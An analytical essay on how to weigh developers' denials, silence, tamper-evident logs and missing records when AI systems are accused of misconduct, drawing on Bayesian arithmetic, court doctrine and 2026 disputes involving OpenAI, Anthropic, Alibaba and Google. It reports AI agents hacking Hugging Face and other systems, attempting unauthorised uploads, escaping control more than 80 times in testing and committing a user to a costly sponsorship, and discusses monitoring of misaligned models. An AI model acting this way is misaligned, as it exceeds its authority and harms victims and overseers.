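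A company can be responsible for what its chatbot tells people. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's website chatbot misinformed them about discounted fares. The tribunal needed the chatbot's words only as proof of what the passenger had been told, which is different from using them as proof of something the airline had done elsewhere.

### What tamper-evident logs can establish

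A log is usually better evidence than a rate or a confession, so it matters whether people can trust it. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. In a common design, the system gives each entry a hash computed from that entry and the previous entry's hash. If someone alters entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. A developer could recompute the entire chain to hide the alteration. To rule this out, the developer has to regularly give the latest hash to someone it doesn't control, such as an auditor.

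Suppose a developer's log contains a customer's instruction, timed at 12:01, to attack a server. The developer lodged a matching hash at 12:05, and the victim complained at 15:00. The hash proves that the entry existed by 12:05 and that nobody has changed it since, so the developer can't have invented it in response to the complaint.

Matching hashes don't prove that the customer sent the instruction in the log. A developer that controls the logging can write a false entry, attach the wrong model version to a true one or route some traffic through a server that logs nothing. The hashes will still match in every case, because they protect only what entered the log. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list logging practices that suppress useful traces as one way to frustrate an investigation. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, they will require automatic logging and govern how logs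 are kept. That should make it harder to have no logs, but a legal duty to keep logs doesn't prove that a particular log is complete.

Records held by people with different interests help more. If the developer's server signs a receipt for every request it handles, a customer with a receipt can expose a missing log entry, but requests that bypass that server have no receipts. An agent that attacks outsiders also leaves traces on their systems. PyPI would have its own record of Mythos 5's upload, and the owners of the 15 machines could have records too. If the developer deleted the upload from its log, comparing the log with these outside records could reveal the deletion.

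Investigators can miss an incident even when the logs are accurate and complete. Before its July report, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, and discovered a fourth incident in August while collecting material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, of which software flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, and found no further cases of similar severity. Hashes could have shown that the transcripts had not changed since the fourth incident took place in January, but could not have helped Anthropic find it.

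## Whether a denial can count as evidence of guilt

A developer's denial is evidence of guilt only if innocent developers deny allegations less often than guilty ones, and they probably don't. Some people take a denial as one more sign of guilt because guilty developers deny what they did. That may be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow unless innocent developers are less likely to do the same.

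An innocent company will nearly always deny a serious accusation, because it wants to keep its customers and risks little by telling the truth. A guilty company also wants to keep its customers, but a false denial can expose it to further claims from investors or regulators, and any employee who knows the truth could leak it. Some guilty companies therefore admit what happened or decline to comment.

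In 1963 a barrister told Mandy Rice-Davies, a witness in a London court case, that Lord Astor denied having had an affair with her. "He would, wouldn't he?" she replied. Her point is a good reason to give a denial little weight as evidence of innocence, but it doesn't make the denial evidence of guilt.

### The arithmetic of a denial

Suppose an adjudicator thinks there is a 0.20 probability that a developer is guilty before the developer responds. Suppose also that 95% of guilty developers would deny the allegation and 99% of innocent ones would. These figures are illustrative. The likelihood ratio of a denial is 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, and the probability of guilt after the denial is

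(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.99) ≈ 0.19.

The denial has made guilt very slightly less likely. If guilty and innocent developers both denied 99% of the time, the probability of guilt would stay at 0.20. Even raising it to 0.30 would require a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, so if 95% of guilty developers denied the allegation, only about 55% of innocent ones could. It's hard to think of a serious allegation that nearly half of innocent companies wouldn't deny.

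The timing of a denial might occasionally change this. An innocent company may need several days to search its logs, whereas a guilty one that already knows what happened can have an answer ready. An immediate, detailed denial could then count slightly against a company that needed to check and could not yet have done so. Huawei's lab answered HonestAGI within a day, but a lab surely knows without checking whether it started from another company's model, so an innocent Huawei could have answered just as fast.

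### Conservation of expected evidence

If a denial raised the probability of guilt, the absence of a denial would have to lower it. Write G for guilt and D for a denial. A guilty developer either denies or doesn't, so the probability of guilt before anyone knows the response is

P(G) = P(D) × P(G | D) + P(not D) × P(G | not D).

This makes P(G) a weighted average of the two probabilities the adjudicator could end up with, so one can be above P(G) only if the other is below it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and reasoning, called this rule "conservation of expected evidence" in a 2007 essay. In the example above, a denial has probability 0.982 and lowers the probability of guilt to 0.194, while no denial has probability 0.018 and raises it to 0.556. The weighted average is 0.20, the adjudicator's starting probability.

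The equation also limits how much an expected denial can prove. Since P(D) × P(G | D) can't exceed P(G), the probability of guilt after a denial can't exceed P(G)/P(D). With a prior of 0.20 and a 98.2% chance of a denial, the maximum is about 0.204. An accuser who says "of course they'll deny it" has therefore conceded that the denial will add almost nothing to the case.

One can test the suspicious reading of a denial by asking whether the accuser would have become more confident of the developer's innocence if it had not denied. Very few accusers would say yes. (The absence of a denial could be an admission, a "no comment" or a failure to answer, and these have very different weights, but their average has to obey the same rule.)

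Yudkowsky's historical example was Earl Warren, then California's attorney general and later Chief Justice of the United States. In February 1942, Warren told a congressional committee that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans since Pearl Harbor was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it convinced him that saboteurs were waiting to strike together. He would surely have taken actual sabotage as evidence of a plot too.

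The absence of sabotage was only weak evidence against a plot, because Warren was right that disciplined saboteurs might wait. Suppose he had initially put the probability of a plot at 10%, and that two quiet months were 80% likely with a plot and 98% likely without one. The quiet should then have lowered his estimate to about 8%. For it to raise the estimate, sabotage would have to be less likely with a plot than without one, perhaps because the plotters were restraining hotheads who would otherwise have acted alone. In that case, Warren should have found an early act of sabotage reassuring. The government went on to remove about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them American citizens. A federal commission reported in the 1980s that it had found no documented act of sabotage or espionage by any of them.

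People can make Warren's mistake about a model as easily as about a company. Qwen3.8 uploaded nothing when Cohere repeated its prompt. A second upload attempt would have strengthened the accusation, so the lack of one must weaken it, even if only slightly. Someone convinced of a hidden mechanism might instead treat the lack of an upload as evidence that Alibaba hid the mechanism well.

### When a false denial is evidence

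A bare denial is weak evidence because almost everyone accused makes one, but a specific statement that turns out to be false is much rarer. Suppose a developer says it has never owned the storage bucket to which its model tried to send a file, and the cloud provider's registration records show otherwise. If 30% of guilty developers and only 5% of innocent ones would make such a false statement, the likelihood ratio is 6. The statement would then raise a prior probability of guilt of 0.20 to 0.60 (prior odds of 0.25, multiplied by 6, give odds of 1.5).

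This effect depends mostly on the assumption that only 5% of innocent developers would make the same false statement. In a large company the press office may not know what the engineers know, and honest mistakes may be common. If 20% of innocent developers would make the statement, the ratio is only 1.5 and the probability rises to 0.27. An adjudicator could also count the same evidence twice. The registration record connects the developer to the bucket, so it would incriminate the developer even without a statement. An adjudicator should first take account of the record and then ask how much the false statement adds.

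American prosecutors can offer a defendant's false exculpatory statement, meaning a false claim that would help clear the defendant if it were true, as evidence that the defendant was conscious of guilt. California's standard instruction tells jurors that they may draw this conclusion only if the defendant knew the statement was false or meant to mislead, and that the statement can't prove guilt by itself. Some federal appeals courts also reject the inference when jurors could find the statement false only by first believing the evidence that proves guilt. A company's plain "we did not do it" usually adds no evidence of guilt for this reason, since the jury would have to decide that the company did it before it could call the denial a lie.

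English judges give juries a similar warning, known as the Lucas direction after *R v Lucas* (1981). The Court of Appeal held that a lie can support the prosecution's case if it was deliberate, concerned a material issue and came from a realisation of guilt and a fear of the truth, and if independent evidence shows that it was a lie. Jurors must therefore rule out innocent reasons for lying, such as shame, or a wish to strengthen a just cause or hide disgraceful behaviour from family. English family judges follow the same reasoning when they decide facts on the balance of probabilities, so it would suit a regulator that works to the civil standard.

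A jury that rules out innocent reasons lowers the denominator of the likelihood ratio. If an investigation of the bucket statement excluded most of the innocent explanations and so cut the 5% to 1%, the same false statement would raise the probability of guilt from 0.20 to about 0.88.

A company may say something false for innocent reasons, such as protecting a customer's identity, hiding an embarrassing but unrelated security lapse or keeping its training methods secret. It is also harder to tell whether a company lied deliberately than whether a person did, since a spokesperson may believe a statement that one of the company's engineers knows to be false. Even a proven lie has to relate to the specific misconduct alleged. A developer that lied about owning the bucket might have been hiding carelessness in its training environments. The lie would then be good evidence of some fault, but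 not of a secret mechanism for collecting files.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken a new California law by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about whether they do. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

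In that reply, OpenAI denied breaking the law. Taken alone, the denial could have meant that the company had put the disputed safeguards in place, that its framework didn't require them, or that the framework wasn't legally binding. Each of these claims needs different evidence, and OpenAI's own documents show which points it was contesting.

The safeguards at issue protect against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, for example by deceiving its overseers or sabotaging research. OpenAI did not claim to have met the full standard for them. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, explains in a section on internal use that OpenAI's monitoring was asynchronous, so it didn't stop harmful actions as they happened. The card adds that this would not be adequate for the formal report on safeguards that OpenAI's framework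 describes. A company rarely concedes such a thing unless it is true, and the later denial of a breach does not undo the concession.

OpenAI's main defence concerned the interpretation of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which assigns safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. For that level, a table in the framework lists misalignment safeguards as required for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. But the neighbouring column, which explains the risk, describes models that combine hacking ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said in the system card that it had recently noticed the wording was ambiguous, and that it had always meant to require these safeguards only for models with both abilities.

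OpenAI's statement about its intentions is weak evidence either way, because a company might well have called the wording ambiguous whether it had knowingly skipped the safeguards or honestly meant the narrower rule. It's more useful to know how people read the framework before anyone had a stake in the answer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review from April 2025, concluded that a High cybersecurity rating "probably" triggered the misalignment safeguards, but also that long-range autonomy might be the crucial trigger and that the framework was unclear. The reviewer called OpenAI "very untrustworthy on AI safety" and so was unlikely to be reading the framework charitably, which makes the review decent evidence that OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity ten months later.

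The critics still probably have the better reading. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that has long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category. If the cybersecurity requirement also depended on autonomy, it would mostly repeat that rule. The overlap wouldn't be complete, because OpenAI described the general rule as a "potential response". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording had been unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

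OpenAI's interpretation also helps the company only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" that ability in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts had confirmed this. Yet OpenAI conceded that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. The system card includes some evidence that the model had it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. This isn't proof, because the framework's definition requires a model to carry out something like a whole cyberattack without direction.

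OpenAI also treated the two abilities differently when it was unsure. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of ability, but it treated the model as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy. In effect, it set the burden of proof differently, requiring proof of safety for cybersecurity but proof of danger for autonomy. The framework doesn't clearly forbid this, but a denial that rests on a lack of evidence is much less reassuring than one based on a good test.

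In the system card's introduction, OpenAI wrote that the High rating was "activating the associated safeguards", which might look like a false exculpatory statement. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which gives the Midas Project's own account, contrasts this with the later concession about monitoring. But if OpenAI's reading of the framework is right, the misalignment safeguards weren't among the associated ones and the sentence was true. An adjudicator would have to accept the critics' interpretation before calling the sentence false, and so couldn't use the sentence as evidence for that interpretation.

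SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it published under the Act, so whether OpenAI broke the law depends largely on whether the Preparedness Framework was that document in February. OpenAI did not publish a separate Frontier Governance Framework for legal compliance until May. A misleading denial could be an independent violation, though the statute exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances. The ambiguity that critics saw in 2025 would help OpenAI claim that exemption.

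The July attack on Hugging Face revived the argument. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, quotes Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, who pointed out that the model behind the attack clearly had long-range autonomy. OpenAI therefore can't use its February defence for the models involved, which were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system. But their abilities in July are weak evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do five months earlier, so the attack doesn't show that the February denial was false.

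No public ruling has settled the February allegation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, enforces SB 53, and his office would not confirm or deny an investigation at the time. On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his allegation that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, and notes that no court has ruled on either. A win on those claims would not by itself establish that OpenAI broke SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

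Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety deceptive. If he proves that, the promises are themselves the misconduct, and the court doesn't need to infer some other wrong from them.

### Evasive answers and past false denials

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) explains that OpenAI had promised in its Frontier Governance Framework to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. It had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was "confident" in its compliance, and added that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.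 It did not say in either statement whether it had assigned the tiers.

A company that gives similar answers to different accusations would probably give them whether or not the accusations were true, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The missing tiers are far better evidence, and anyone can check the system cards for them.

Evasive wording can count a little against a company, because a guilty company with careful lawyers has reason to avoid a specific false statement. But lawyers write narrow statements for innocent clients too. If 60% of guilty companies and 40% of innocent ones would avoid addressing the specific allegation, an evasive answer raises a 20% prior probability of guilt to about 27%. A precise follow-up question is usually more informative than a close reading of the first answer.

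The Midas Project tried this with Google in February 2026, after Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had committed to running new risk evaluations for any material increase in performance. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added on follow-up that Google had run further evaluations. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model.

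If so, the first answer was false. But the same underlying model can also score much higher in a mode that uses more computation, and only Google's records would show which model it was serving that week. The evidence is a reason to ask for those records, but it doesn't meet the Lucas requirement that independent evidence show the statement to be a lie, let alone a deliberate one.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave an answer that is easier to assess. It had promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK, and then released a coding model with a score of 71.9%. It argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. This was a denial of interpretation, with the number itself not in dispute, so an adjudicator can compare xAI's argument with the wording of its promise and largely ignore the question of whether xAI is honest.

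A developer's honesty matters more when its denial concerns facts that only it knows. Suppose a developer with a good record would deny a true allegation 40% of the time and a false one 99% of the time. Its denial lowers the probability of guilt from a prior of 0.20 to about 0.09. A developer with a record of false denials might deny both kinds 99% of the time, so its denial leaves the probability at 0.20. Past false denials can therefore stop a new denial from being evidence of innocence, but they don't make it evidence of guilt, although a history of similar misconduct may justify a higher prior.

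### What known admissions leave out

Developers sometimes admit that their models misbehaved. Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins during hacking tests. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack and called it a "warning shot". IBTimes UK reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Google acknowledged much less about Deep Think, saying it had done extra evaluations but conceding no misbehaviour or breach.

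Anthropic accepted that the break-ins happened and revised its account of the cause. OpenAI accepted that its agents attacked Hugging Face but disputed fault. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. An adjudicator shouldn't treat OpenAI's admission of the attack as an admission of fault.

Such cases don't show how often guilty developers admit what they did, because outsiders don't know how many incidents went unreported. OpenAI's admission rate was 100% if its 80 reports covered every loss of control, but only 10% if there were 800. The unreported incidents may include some that a company concealed and some that it never noticed, as Anthropic at first failed to notice its fourth break-in. A company that searches its logs thoroughly will also have more to admit than one that doesn't look,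 so a long list of admissions is poor evidence that a company behaves worse than its competitors.

The circumstances of an admission also matter. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, and a figure that a company volunteers is better evidence of openness than one it has to give. Companies may also admit incidents mainly when a victim is about to reveal them. If so, the known admissions would show little about incidents without an outside witness.

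A better estimate would start from incidents discovered by someone other than the developer. If investigators used victims' server logs to identify 20 intrusions by AI agents, and the developers responsible had already disclosed five of them, that would suggest a disclosure rate of about 25% for intrusions that victims can detect. To measure how informative denials are, investigators would also need to know how often developers denied allegations that turned out to be false.

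The more often guilty developers admit what they did, the more a denial counts in favour of innocence, because fewer of the developers who deny are guilty. Accusers sometimes cite one company's candour to make another company's denial look worse, when it should make the denial more credible.

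## What silence, missing records and partial answers show

Alibaba appears to have said nothing in public about Cohere's accusation by the end of October 2026. People often take such silence as a sign of guilt, which is more reasonable than taking a denial as one. A company with evidence in its favour usually wants to publish it, so a company that publishes nothing may have no such evidence. How much the silence proves depends on whether the company has any relevant evidence and what it would lose by releasing it.

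### The disclosure argument

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed this argument in separate papers in 1981. They considered sellers who know how good their products are and can prove it. These sellers can withhold the truth but can't lie about it.

Suppose every developer has tested its model for unauthorised uploads and received a safety score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. If customers assume a silent developer scored 50, the average, every developer above 50 will publish. The silent ones then average 25, so every developer above 25 will publish too. This continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing, and customers should assume that any developer who stays silent scored 0. Economists call this process unravelling.

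Silence implies the worst score only if publishing does a developer little harm, customers can verify scores, and everyone knows that the scores exist. If publishing reveals trade secrets, and this harms a developer as much as losing 20 points would, only those scoring above 40 will publish, and the silent ones will average 20. If publishing does no harm but a quarter of developers never ran the test, those scoring below about 33 can stay silent and hide among the untested, and the silent group will average about 33. In both cases the silent group still averages less than the 50 of developers overall, but silence no longer implies the worst score. If developers could invent scores, neither publishing a score nor withholding one would prove anything.

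People don't draw the full inference from silence even when the conditions for it hold. In laboratory games that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin described in 2021, players who received no report guessed too favourably about what the other player was hiding. But the games left out most of the reasons an innocent company has for staying silent, so the public could easily judge a real company's silence too harshly.

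### Why innocent developers stay silent

Alibaba's training environments might support the innocent explanation of the upload attempt, but publishing them would show competitors how it trains its agents. The storage bucket may have belonged to a customer whose identity Alibaba has promised to protect. In other cases, publishing a full account would show attackers how to exploit an unfixed weakness.

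Lawyers also tend to advise clients to say as little as possible, because an opponent can use any statement in a later lawsuit and early statements are often wrong. Anthropic, for instance, had to withdraw its first explanation of why its models attacked real targets. Guilty and innocent companies get much the same advice, so a company's silence is weak evidence of guilt or innocence.

Suppose an adjudicator starts with a 0.20 probability that a claim is true, and thinks a developer would stay silent 90% of the time if it were. If the developer would stay silent only 30% of the time when the claim is false, silence raises the probability to

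(0.20 × 0.9) / (0.20 × 0.9 + 0.80 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43.

If innocent developers would stay silent 80% of the time, the result is only about 0.22. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that the adjudicator should focus on estimating how often innocent developers would stay silent. That estimate determines whether silence is strong evidence or almost none, whereas changing the 90% to 100% would barely affect either result.

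Alibaba's silence seems closer to the second case. Outsiders would have to take its cloud records on trust, and no authority appears to have asked for them. The silence would mean more if an independent expert offered to inspect the records in confidence and Alibaba refused, because confidentiality would remove most of its trade-secret and privacy objections. An adjudicator can often learn more by making such an offer than by interpreting silence.

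### When courts may draw an inference

Courts sometimes have to ignore a person's silence, even if it is informative, because the person has a right to stay silent. In *Griffin v. California* (1965), a prosecutor told a murder jury that the defendant could have explained what happened and had chosen not to. The US Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to testify against themselves, forbids prosecutors from making this argument and judges from telling jurors that silence is evidence of guilt. The court reasoned that such comments penalise people for using a constitutional right.

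The rule in civil cases is looser. In *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976), the Supreme Court let a prison disciplinary board count an inmate's silence against him. The Court cited the prevailing rule that the Fifth Amendment permits adverse inferences in civil cases when parties refuse to testify in response to evidence against them. The board still needed other evidence, because silence alone could not have justified punishing the inmate.

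The Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that a company has no Fifth Amendment privilege. *Braswell v. United States* (1988) adds that an employee who keeps a company's records must produce them under a subpoena even if they incriminate the employee personally. A developer therefore can't withhold its logs on the ground that they would incriminate it. An engineer can still refuse to testify, and some federal courts have let civil juries count that refusal against the employer.

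State law can be stricter. California's Evidence Code forbids judges and juries to infer anything from the use of a privilege, in civil or criminal cases. The rule covers an engineer's refusal to testify, a company's confidential communications with its lawyers and, within limits, its trade secrets. A company that ignores a question without claiming a privilege gets no such protection. A jury may consider a party's failure to explain the evidence against it, or its wilful suppression of evidence, and should distrust weak evidence from a party that could have offered something stronger.

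The EU's Court of Justice gave companies a limited right to silence in *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a case about the investigation of a suspected plastics cartel. The European Commission can make a company answer factual questions and hand over documents, even if they help to prove an infringement, but it can't make the company give answers that amount to admitting one. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, the Commission could make Alibaba say whether its training environments saved files to a particular bucket, but not whether it had negligently broken the Act.

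The AI Act also lets the Commission fine a provider for ignoring a request for information or answering it incompletely. A fine is often better than an adverse inference because it penalises the refusal without anyone having to guess what the missing answer would have been.

### Lost and destroyed records

Sometimes a company produces no record because it no longer has one. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic records that it should have kept for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and can't restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, such as letting both sides present evidence about the loss. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the records before presuming that they were unfavourable to that party, telling jurors to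 presume this, or deciding the whole case against the party.

Until the current version of the rule took effect in December 2015, some federal courts allowed an adverse inference when a party had lost records through negligence alone. The committee that drafted the new version pointed out that a careless party may have lost records that would have helped it. Carelessness destroys favourable and unfavourable records about equally often, so a careless loss has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Someone who deletes records to keep them out of court usually has a reason to fear them.

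A retention setting can meet the intent requirement. Some of Google's internal chats were deleted after 24 hours by default, and the company left employees to decide which ones to keep for litigation. In a suit by Epic Games, Judge James Donato found in 2023 that Google had intended to keep chats out of the case. He told the jury it could infer that the deleted chats were unfavourable to Google, and Epic won. In the US government's separate case about Google's search business, another judge criticised the practice but imposed no sanctions, saying they would not have changed his assessment of liability.

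The American rule on research misconduct, 42 CFR Part 93, also distinguishes between kinds of missing record. It covers alleged fabrication, falsification and plagiarism in research funded by the US Public Health Service. Under the previous version, missing records could be evidence of misconduct if a researcher had recklessly failed to keep them and this departed significantly from accepted practice in the field.

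The current text, which institutions have had to follow since January 2026, is narrower. Destroying records is evidence of misconduct if the institution proves that the researcher did so intentionally or knowingly after learning of the allegations. Refusing to provide records is evidence of misconduct if the researcher claims to have them. The institution must still prove the misconduct itself.

This rule is easier to satisfy than Rule 37(e) in one respect. Suppose a researcher hears of an allegation and, a week later, knowingly deletes the disputed data to free up disk space. The deletion would probably count as evidence under the research rule, but under Rule 37(e) the other side would also have to prove that the researcher intended to deprive it of the data. The research rule seems preferable for a regulator investigating a developer, because it's much easier to prove when a company learned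 of an allegation than why it deleted something.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Partial answers are harder to interpret than silence, and they are one of the main complaints in California's lawsuit against OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office filed the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The complaint relies on section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which concerns ending public nuisances. IBTimes UK reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, as well as court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct.

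The state's factual claims are still allegations, made "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for things a party believes but doesn't claim to know directly. The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models during experiments while assuring the public that it supervised them constantly, and that it missed signs of trouble in the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to the state, other incidents involved foreign government databases and an attack on OpenAI's own systems in which agents gained administrator access.

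California Attorney General Rob Bonta also objects to OpenAI's answers to the state's subpoenas, describing them as a "smattering" of public information, the company's own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications that describe selected incidents in general terms. The state says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times that the scope of the problem was not fully known because the company had not answered the office's detailed questions.

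OpenAI denies stonewalling. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that the company said it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged "constructively" with the office and would continue to do so. Both sides' factual accounts could be true, because a company can give several briefings without answering a particular written question or producing a particular document.

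OpenAI also had limited time to respond. A California Attorney General press release posted on 2 October says that Bonta had served the subpoena the day before, while CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* puts his statement about it on the preceding Wednesday, in late September. Either way, OpenAI had less than seven weeks before the state sued. That was enough time to list incidents it had already counted, but perhaps not to check every related log for personal data and privileged material. The complaint mentions more than one subpoena, and OpenAI would have had even less time to answer any later one.

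#### What the 80 incidents show

According to California Attorney General Bonta, OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing. His accompanying statement calls the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes it as one of at least 80 "reported cyber incidents". Mint's description goes further than the admission, because a loss of control might mean that an agent broke into somebody's server or only that it ignored an instruction inside a test. IBTimes UK also notes that these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

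The number does strengthen the disclosure argument in one respect. OpenAI could not have counted 80 incidents without some record of them, so the state knows that more evidence exists. Trade secrets are also a weaker reason for withholding it from the attorney general than from the public, since California law restricts what officials may disclose about confidential business information obtained by an investigative subpoena. Mint notes that OpenAI published a framework on 16 September, promising to err towards transparency even when an incident's significance was uncertain. A company that meant this would publish some harmless incidents too, so its silence about the others is a little more suspicious.

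But OpenAI had an obvious innocent reason to be careful, because the office asking the questions was considering whether to sue it. Descriptions of incidents might also reveal weaknesses in other organisations' systems. So the state's allegation, if true, makes it only somewhat more likely that the withheld records contain something embarrassing, and gives little indication whether that is another serious attack, a long list of minor failures or a poor system for noticing either.

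OpenAI's claim that no other incident was as severe is more useful, because it is specific enough to check. In response, the state cites an incident from June. Myrow reports that an OpenAI agent allegedly hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics. This example alone doesn't show that OpenAI's claim was false, because whether it was as severe as an attack by hundreds of agents over two and a half days depends on what the agent took and how one defines severity.

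A partial answer is much more informative when the person asking chooses which part to see. Suppose OpenAI had 80 incidents on file and described 20 of them, none of them serious. If OpenAI chose the 20, a sceptic could reasonably reply that it had left out the bad ones. If the attorney general chose them at random, and ten of the 80 were serious, the sample would have a less than 5% chance of missing all ten. The state could learn a lot from 20 complete records without making OpenAI produce all 80, although the sample could still miss a single terrible incident.

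#### What the court could infer

The state's two claims, that OpenAI misled its customers and that it created a nuisance, don't depend on the subpoena answers being inadequate. Even if a judge agreed that the answers were inadequate, that wouldn't prove either claim. It might support an inference about what the missing records contain, if OpenAI had no valid reason to withhold them. Associated Press quotes Bonta's argument that the true extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". That uncertainty might justify an order for more records, but it isn't evidence that the violations are extensive.

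The lawsuit gives the state a better way to get those records. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, when each side can demand documents from the other, could produce a fuller account. Myrow adds that this could happen only if the case doesn't settle before trial. If a judge rejected OpenAI's objections and ordered it to produce the incident records, a continued refusal would be far stronger evidence than its current answers, because the judge would already have ruled out most of the innocent explanations.

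OpenAI also has to be careful about deleting anything. Fifteen other states have demanded that it preserve its Hugging Face records. Rule 37(e) does not govern cases in California state courts, but California similarly protects a party that loses electronic records through the routine, good-faith operation of its systems. In 2023 a state appeals court held that this protection doesn't apply once litigation is reasonably foreseeable. If OpenAI lost relevant logs now, it could hardly claim that litigation was unforeseeable.

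By 23 November 2026, when The News International published *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, Attorney General Bonta had repeated his accusations in a newsletter. There appears to have been no ruling by then, and no formal answer from OpenAI in court. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after being served to respond, so the lack of an answer by that date is not evidence for or against the accusations.

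### Missing agent logs

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, argues that if an agent's developer never recorded what the agent did, this should count against the developer. The argument draws partly on a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

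A good log would show what Heyneman had authorised, how the agent arrived at the sponsorship and whether the software asked him to approve it. Without one, a court would have the messages to the organisers but might have to choose between his account and the company's. The company also decides what to record. It could save every click on an "approve" button but not the text the user saw before clicking, and that log would make almost every user look responsible.

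Yao would treat missing, selectively designed or self-serving logs as evidence of defective design. A court could then draw an adverse inference against whoever controlled the logging, or shift the burden of proof to them. This would go further than the Product Liability Directive's presumption for withheld evidence, which arguably doesn't apply to logs that never existed. The strongest reason for the rule is that developers would otherwise benefit from recording as little as possible. It also suits open-weight models, because the duty would fall on the business that runs the agent and controls its logs, not on a developer that receives none.

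The main objection is that it would punish companies for ordinary retention limits. Companies delete logs to save money and protect customers, and EU data protection law forbids them to keep personal data longer than necessary. OpenAI faced this conflict in 2025, when a federal magistrate judge in the *New York Times*' copyright case ordered it to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments. Its obligation to keep new logs ended that September.

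Yao makes no exception for logs that a company deletes on schedule. The paper recommends familiar legal tools such as sanctions for destroying evidence, and courts using those would normally excuse routine deletion that happened before anyone could foresee a dispute. But treating a missing log as a design defect could bypass that protection. The table uses invented percentages to show how much the reason for a gap in the records changes the probability that the developer was at fault, starting from 0.20.

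| Why there is no log | How often this happens if the developer was at fault | How often if it was not | Probability of fault afterwards |
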